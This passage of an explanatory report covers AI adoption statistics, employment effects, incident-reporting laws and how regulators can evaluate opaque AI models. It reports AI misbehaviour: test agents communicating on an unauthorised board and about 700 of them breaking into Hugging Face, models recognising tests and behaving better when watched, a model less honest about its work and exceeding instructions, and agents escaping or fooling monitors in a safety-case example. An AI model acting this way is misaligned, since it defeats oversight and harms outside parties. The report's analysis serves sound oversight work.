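| Start of 2024 | "Producing goods or services" | 4.6% |
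| September 2025 | "Producing goods or services" | 10% |
| November 2025 | "Any of its business functions" | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | "Any of its business functions" | 17–20% |
| July 2026 | "Any of its business functions" | 22% |

The share rose by 18.3 percentage points from the first reading to the last, and 7.3 of those points appeared between September and November 2025, when the question changed. Use probably grew in those two months too, but growth at the earlier pace would explain only about half a point. The new wording therefore accounts for nearly 7 points, more than a third of the apparent rise.

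The broader question gave an answer about 1.7 times as high as the old one. If the ratio was the same in 2023, the first reading would have been about 6.4 percent on the new question, and AI use would have grown about three and a half times in under three years. Ignoring the change in the question would make that growth look sixfold. Nobody can check the ratio for 2023, when firms may have used AI for a different mix of work.

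The old wording also misled people about the level of use. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used answers to the old question to argue that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". It weighted each firm by its number of employees and estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11 percent. Using the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put the employment-weighted share at 32 percent between November 2025 and January 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* suggests that the old question largely explains the low American figures that had puzzled researchers. If the two kinds of use are related in America as they are in Europe, American firms use AI about as much as Dutch ones.

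Bonney and colleagues' unweighted figure was only 18 percent, because large firms use AI more and most firms are small. A government should use the unweighted figure to estimate how many businesses might need advice, and the weighted figure to estimate how many people work in affected firms.

A survey of executives in the same months gave a much higher figure. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない?* (2026), a Japanese report on the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Firm Data on AI*, says that 78 percent of American firms in the survey used some form of AI. Differences in the firms surveyed and in what counted as AI probably explain much of the gap with the Census figure. The survey also covered Britain, Germany and Australia. Executives in the four countries used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28 percent did not use it at all. A yes-or-no question counts a firm that tries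 a chatbot once the same as one that has automated a department.

Even so, the new Census question seems to give consistent results. In the winter of 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that firms expected AI use to reach 22 percent within six months, and it reached that level by July. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that the Bureau has since proposed changing the survey to cover AI's economic effects.

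### Data and AI in the national accounts

Statisticians have also changed how they count AI in GDP. In March 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP. Under the 2008 standard, a firm that built a database could count the cost of organising it as investment, but not the cost of obtaining the data. The 2025 standard treats data as an asset that firms produce, provided they use it in production for more than a year. It classifies AI as a kind of computer software and recommends showing it separately.

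Few firms sell the data they collect, so there is usually no market price, and statisticians instead value the data at what it cost to produce. Suppose a company sells $100 million of services, buys $40 million of supplies and pays staff $10 million to collect and label data for its own use. Its value added (its contribution to GDP) would have been recorded as $60 million under the old standard. Under the new one, the same work also counts as producing a $10 million asset, so its value added is $70 million.

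Kuznets faced the same kind of choice when he decided whether to count housework. Counting data makes sense, because a company that spends money on data it will use for years is investing, much as it would by buying a machine. But the cost of data is a poor guide to how useful it is, and the label "AI" will not cover all of AI's contribution. For example, a law firm that pays a monthly fee for a chatbot is buying a service, which the accounts treat as a running cost. Countries are due to adopt the standard around 2029 or 2030. Statisticians will then have to revise earlier years as well, so that the change in method isn't mistaken for growth.

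### Young workers in exposed occupations

Many recent graduates think AI is making it harder to find work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a survey in which 47 percent said AI had affected hiring in their field. Labour statistics do not record why an employer didn't hire someone, so economists compare workers whose jobs AI might be able to do with workers whose jobs it probably can't.

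The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, in firms that appear in the records throughout the period. They measured each occupation's exposure by how susceptible its tasks were to automation by a language model, according to ratings based on the AI model GPT-4. They then sorted occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

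Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had reduced hiring rather than increased layoffs.

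The study's headline figure has changed between versions, partly because the measure changed. The first version reported a 13 percent decline after adjusting for events that affected particular firms, while the 19 percent figure has no such adjustment. Without the adjustment, the figure for July 2025 would have been 15 percent, so the gap widened by four points in a year, not six.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, which is what one would expect if AI were responsible. Leaving out technology firms or allowing for interest rates made little difference, but three other results make the cause or size of the gap less certain:

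- Exposed occupations employ many more graduates. Comparing the most and least exposed groups, the relative fall in young people's employment was 18 percentage points, but only 9 after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people acquire at college, or something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.
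- Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations grew faster than in the least exposed early in the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022 it had returned to about its earlier relative level. The later fall is therefore more than the end of a boom, but the two kinds of occupation clearly respond differently to events unrelated to AI.
- The gap is much smaller in a national Census survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was 2 percentage points, which was within the range of sampling error, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services but differed widely for education, health and public administration.

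Administrative records give some support to the payroll result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) groups workers by state and industry and finds that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these groups fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Hiring of young people in those groups also fell. These records cover far more employers than ADP's, but industry is a cruder measure of exposure than occupation, because a bank employs both programmers and security guards.

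### No spike in graduate unemployment

A month after the Stanford update, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reported that unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that grew out of the unemployment count of 1940. They compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years because graduates start looking for work in summer. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, summer unemployment among graduates had averaged between 6.3 and 7.8 percent since 2022.

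Fairlie and Wu then compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had not been to college. If AI had closed off graduates' first jobs, recent graduates' unemployment should have risen more than that of either group, but they found no significant difference. They also counted people who said they wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployed. This made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the broader rate still showed no significant increase.

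This result and the Stanford one can both be right, because a young person who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. The payroll study counts this as a loss of employment in an exposed occupation, while the household survey counts the person as employed. This effect could be large, since the Stanford figures show that exposed occupations provided about 57% of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022.

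| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 |
| Jobs in the three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 |
| All jobs | 100 | 98 |

The exposed occupations lost about six jobs, but the others gained about four. Even if everyone affected by the net loss became unemployed, unemployment would rise by only about two percentage points over three and a half years. Some of them may have gone back to college instead, in which case the survey would not count them as unemployed.

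The two studies also measure change over different periods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the total change since 2022, whereas Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in 2026. A slow decline could add up to the first result without producing a jump in 2026. The household survey also has small samples of young workers in particular occupations, so it could miss a moderate effect. New graduates' exposure to AI is hard to measure because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and some graduates have never had one.

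Remote work makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on jobs, since many jobs that AI might do can also be done from home. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

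Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, describe a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In an experiment, they also asked managers at 1,435 German firms how they would meet a lasting need for extra work, telling half that the tasks were standardised and half that the tasks required judgement. The second group was about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. This suggests that replacement depends on the tasks as well as on the worker's age, though the question was hypothetical.

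There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. Fairlie and Wu's result offers some reassurance to officials worried about mass unemployment, but less about how people will gain experience in occupations that hire fewer beginners.

### Which incidents developers must report

A survey of AI use needs a representative sample of ordinary firms, but a serious AI accident may occur at only one company, which the sample could miss. Governments have therefore begun to require developers to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set different reporting rules.

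| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Large developers of models above a similar threshold |
| What they must report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Incidents defined much as in California |
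| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Starting date | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European Union's voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for the first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

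California counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident contributes, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that broke into a company and stole $10 million would normally fall below that limit. The high limit spares officials reports of trivial faults, but they will also hear little about near misses that could help them prevent a disaster. They will also need to compare the number of reports with how much people use AI, as historians compared boiler explosions with miles travelled.

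### The Medicare portal and the Hugging Face break-in

The deadlines generally run from when a developer learns of an incident, or decides that one has occurred, rather than from the incident itself. For example, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September.

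Even if OpenAI learned of the access as late as 31 August, it took ten days to tell the Australian government, longer than the 72 hours New York allows. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. These comparisons are hypothetical, because access to a portal would not by itself meet California's definition of a reportable incident, and none of the three laws requires a developer to warn the Australian government. A tighter deadline also would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI learned of the access.

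Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. A company that follows the European code should report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days of discovering the model's likely role. The deadline would have been 25 July, assuming the code covers agents in an internal test, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the underlying legal duty.

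METR examined records of the agents' actions and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An official register could count this as one incident or as 700, but either count would leave out what METR found. The communication between agents may worry a government more than the break-in, since it shows that a safeguard had failed before any outsider was harmed. Hugging Face's own records could show an intrusion but not this earlier failure, and explaining the agents' behaviour required records from the company running them. An incident report therefore needs to include what the agents were trying to do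 and which safeguards failed, and an outside investigator needs enough of the original records to check the report.

### Figures that only the companies can produce

Governments have no survey of how much AI research is now done by AI, so they rely on figures that companies choose to publish. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. This figure does not measure how much of the research Claude could have done alone, because people may still have chosen the problems and corrected the mistakes.

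In September Anthropic published a measure closer to that question, estimating that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. These ratings might overstate Claude's role, just as banks' own risk models could underestimate the banks' risks.

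A constant bias of this kind cannot explain the increase, however. If the models wrongly credited Claude with one in ten of the tasks that people had led, the true figure for August would be about 18 percent instead of the reported 26. But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 10 percent in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1 percent. Bias could account for much of the rise only if the rating models changed, or if the newer tasks were harder to judge.

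Outsiders could test this by rating a random sample of the tasks, much as Census statisticians checked the 1937 unemployment registration by visiting a sample of postal routes. The outsiders would need access to Anthropic's internal records and an agreed definition of leading a piece of research. Other companies would have to use the same definition before anyone could add up or compare their figures. OpenAI's published success rates, for example, measure how often its agents finish research tasks on their own, not what share of research they lead.

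## Judging AI systems whose inner workings cannot be read

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the state's complaint that the company provides a service "without fully knowing how it works". The makers of diphtheria serum couldn't explain their product either, but German officials certified it because they could measure how well it protected guinea pigs. AI regulators can also gather evidence without fully understanding how a model works, using repeated tests, trials with people, the model's internal computations, and written arguments that combine all of these.

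### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 3,000 tasks and it never does the thing the tester is worried about. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be

(1 − p)^3000

A model that fails one time in a thousand has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. A model that fails more often is even less likely to pass them all, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. For any large number of tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at the same confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

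A limit of 0.1 percent sounds strict, but at a million uses a day it still allows 1,000 failures daily.

| Failure rate the tester wants to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 in about three years |

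The true rate could be much lower, or zero. The limit also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grading software misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the tests as independent random draws from the ways people will use the model. If the tests leave out some kinds of use, the calculated maximum can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose 1 percent of real uses are very long conversations, which the tester left out, and the model fails in a fifth of them. At a million uses a day, that makes 2,000 failures, twice the calculated maximum, even if the model never fails at anything else.

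*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor changes in the wording or format of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. People who want a model to misbehave will look for wording that works, so their requests are far from a random sample.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl have a two-stage proposal for regulators to certify AI systems roughly as they certify aircraft, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They point out that no major AI law or framework gives a number for acceptable risk.

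In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl argue that engineers cannot work out the acceptable rate by themselves, and compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel. They leave it to governments to decide how to hold the debate over the rate.

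In the second stage, a tester measures the system without looking inside it. For a car's automatic brakes, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Take a photograph in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies with added glare, scratches or sensor noise.
2. For each copy, record the system's confidence in its favourite wrong answer.
3. Fit a bell curve to those scores and calculate how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake.
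4. Repeat this for many photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.
5. Issue the certificate if the total is below the authority's limit.

The third step lets the tester learn from near misses instead of waiting for failures. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 percent of the true answer. But the method depends on the scores following a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, and they often did not when researchers added typing errors to a language model's input. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in the cases the researchers checked, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

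The margin in the fourth step is a bigger obstacle than Levy and Perl suggest. They calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions and therefore gives wide margins. At 99 percent confidence, a margin of one in a thousand requires about 2.3 million photographs. A margin of one in a billion, the figure they borrow from aviation, requires about 2.3 billion billion, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million photographs a second.

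The braking example is only a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl have not certified a real system. A certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range, which make up much of what officials worry about with a general-purpose language model. The first stage could still be useful, because it would make an authority state publicly how much risk it accepts. However, if the authority chose a number that nobody could measure, it would repeat the mistake Congress made with flood-control benefits in 1936.

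### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Some risks depend on what a person can do with a model's help. Officials have worried for several years that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology questions, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results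 did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, though chance could explain that difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

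This does not prove that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial provided little evidence about the difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By a rough calculation, an 80 percent chance would have required more than 600 people. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

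In the trial, about 95 percent of novices failed to complete the sequence in eight weeks with the best models of mid-2025 and a fully equipped laboratory. That is reassuring about novices using those models, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong.

The models were also soon out of date. GPT-5 came out when the trial had about two weeks left. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which nobody in the trial had used. They warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. A regulator can't wait eight months for a trial of every new model, but it could use occasional trials to calibrate cheaper tests. Knowing what a given score on a written test had meant in a real laboratory would give it a better idea of what a higher score might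 mean.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. Unlike those cars, which were programmed to detect tests, a model can learn to detect them in training without anyone intending it.

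In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. A tenfold rise is worrying, but a single experiment can't show how common such rises are in the models people use. A model may also recognise a test without giving any sign of it, and recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how it behaves.

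How much this weakens a test result depends on how many tests the model recognises. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so of the 3,000 tests without a failure, only those it did not recognise are evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,940 | 0.10% |
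| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.13% |
| 80% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

If a model recognises 20.6 percent of tests, the result is nearly as good as before, but at 99 percent it is almost worthless. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost (2026) cites an accuracy of about 80 percent for leading models at detecting evaluations, and says they adjust their behaviour accordingly. The table probably overstates the result's value at that level, because the tests a model fails to recognise may be the easy or ordinary ones, where it had little reason to misbehave.

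OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Testers can try to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But that level may be too lenient if nobody can tell when a model has recognised a test without saying so.

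### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can prove how very small networks will behave, and have done so for a network of about 300 artificial neurons designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The proof covers every input in a given range, so it holds even if the network could recognise a test. But the work grows so fast with network size that Levy and Perl consider it impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and modern language models are far larger.

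Interpretability researchers look for partial explanations instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to something they can name, such as a false statement. A typical study might go like this:

1. Collect many examples in which the model lies and many in which it tells the truth.
2. Record the activations for each example.
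3. Find a weighted sum of the activations that is high for lies and low for true statements.
4. Check whether it also separates examples that the researchers had set aside.
5. Strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is running, and see whether it lies more or less.

The fifth step matters because a pattern may accompany lying without causing it, much as extra heartbeats accompanied heart damage.

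Before a law could rely on such a detector, somebody would have to measure how often it is wrong. Suppose it catches 95 percent of lies and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest answers, and the model lies once in 10,000 answers. In a million answers there are 100 lies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. An investigator could use it to choose which answers to examine, but a regulator could hardly fine a company over a single alarm.

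Calibrating the detector is also difficult, because researchers need examples that they know are lies. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie, or train it to. A detector that works on those examples may miss lies that a model tells without being told or trained to, just as a formula from Nevada gave the wrong yields in Kazakhstan. Researchers would have to repeat the work for each new model, because the same pattern can mean something else in a different model. And if a developer trained its model not to set off the detector, the model might learn to lie in a way that the detector misses.

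A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its activations, but developers now report that it is becoming a less reliable way to see what the model is doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Rost is more pessimistic about access to the model itself. He argues that even an evaluator with all the weights and training records may be unable to predict what a model will do in use, because it behaves differently when evaluated. He is probably right for now. But the weights do not change when someone studies them, so an inspector with a copy can run the model on thousands of disguised situations and compare its activations each time, which is impossible without the weights. Access is therefore worth having even though nobody can yet interpret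 most of what it reveals.

### Arguments that a system is safe

No single kind of evidence covers everything a regulator wants to know, so several industries combine different kinds in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

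A much simplified safety case might claim that an AI agent will not damage other people's computers while it is in training.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | Other strong models tried to break out and failed | It finds a route that they did not try |
| If it gets out, a monitor will notice | The monitor caught staged escapes | It hides its actions better than the staged agents did |
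| Staff can stop it in time | Drills in which the system paused automatically | It acts faster than the drills assumed |

Setting the argument out like this shows a reviewer which claims depend on the model behaving well and where one weakness could affect several claims. If each safeguard failed independently once in a hundred times, all three would fail together once in a million. But an agent clever enough to break out may also be able to fool the monitor, so the real chance could be much higher.

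OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 that call for an argument of this kind before the reinforcement learning stage of training. Several senior managers should review the argument, and each should be able to veto the training, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The guidelines do not firmly require full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also do not cover how a model is used after training.

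By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now thinks the responsible approach is to train its leading models without live internet access. OpenAI's leaders then proposed that every company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability, but they left open how anyone would enforce this.

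Zvi thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He also thinks they should treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because an attempt is evidence against any claim that depends on the model's good behaviour.

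The main weakness is that the developer writes the argument and, at OpenAI, its own managers decide whether to accept it. Outsiders would need enough time to look for flaws in the argument. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says independent testing often needs at least 20.

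### Whether a model is like a drug

Medicine offers the best precedent for approving something that nobody can explain. A regulator can approve a drug without knowing how it works if a trial shows that it saves more patients than it kills. On this view, governments should demand larger and better tests of how AI systems behave, rather than delay approval until people understand how the systems work.

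American regulators already treat some AI this way. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates the FDA's highest, partly because the agency can recall a product. He notes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. These ratings are one person's judgement. Most of the authorised devices do a single narrow job, and none used generative AI.

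Behavioural tests have also caught problems in general-purpose models. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks to further some long-term goal.

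The opposing view is that a drug cannot detect whether it is in a trial, whereas an AI model might. Tuberculosis bacteria did adapt to streptomycin in the 1940s, but they were responding to the drug rather than to being studied, and would have done the same in any hospital. If a model behaves well only when tested, its trial results do not show how it will behave in ordinary use, and a larger trial would not fix this.

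This objection is sound, but behavioural evidence is still useful. Patients and doctors in drug trials may also act differently if they know who is getting the drug, so researchers hide that information where they can. The equivalent for AI is to keep the model from detecting that it is being tested, and the rate of evaluation awareness measures how often this fails. While the rate is low, the comparison with drug trials is reasonably good. If it gets close to 100 percent, regulators will have to rely on watching models in real use or on evidence from inside them.

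A second difference, which may cause more trouble in practice, is that developers replace their models every few months, while a drug's formula stays the same after approval. The next version can also be worse, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices by agreeing with a maker in advance on which changes it can make without a new review. Developers of general-purpose models would find it harder to list such changes, because they often don't know what a round of training will change until they test the result.

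The kind of harm also matters. If a model occasionally gives bad tax advice, a regulator can let a few thousand people use it, count the mistakes and then decide whether to allow more. It can't use that method for a failure that might kill thousands of people the first time it happens. In that case, the regulator has better reason to rely on safeguards that would work even if the model tried to get around them, such as keeping it off the internet, than on any number of tests in which it behaved well.
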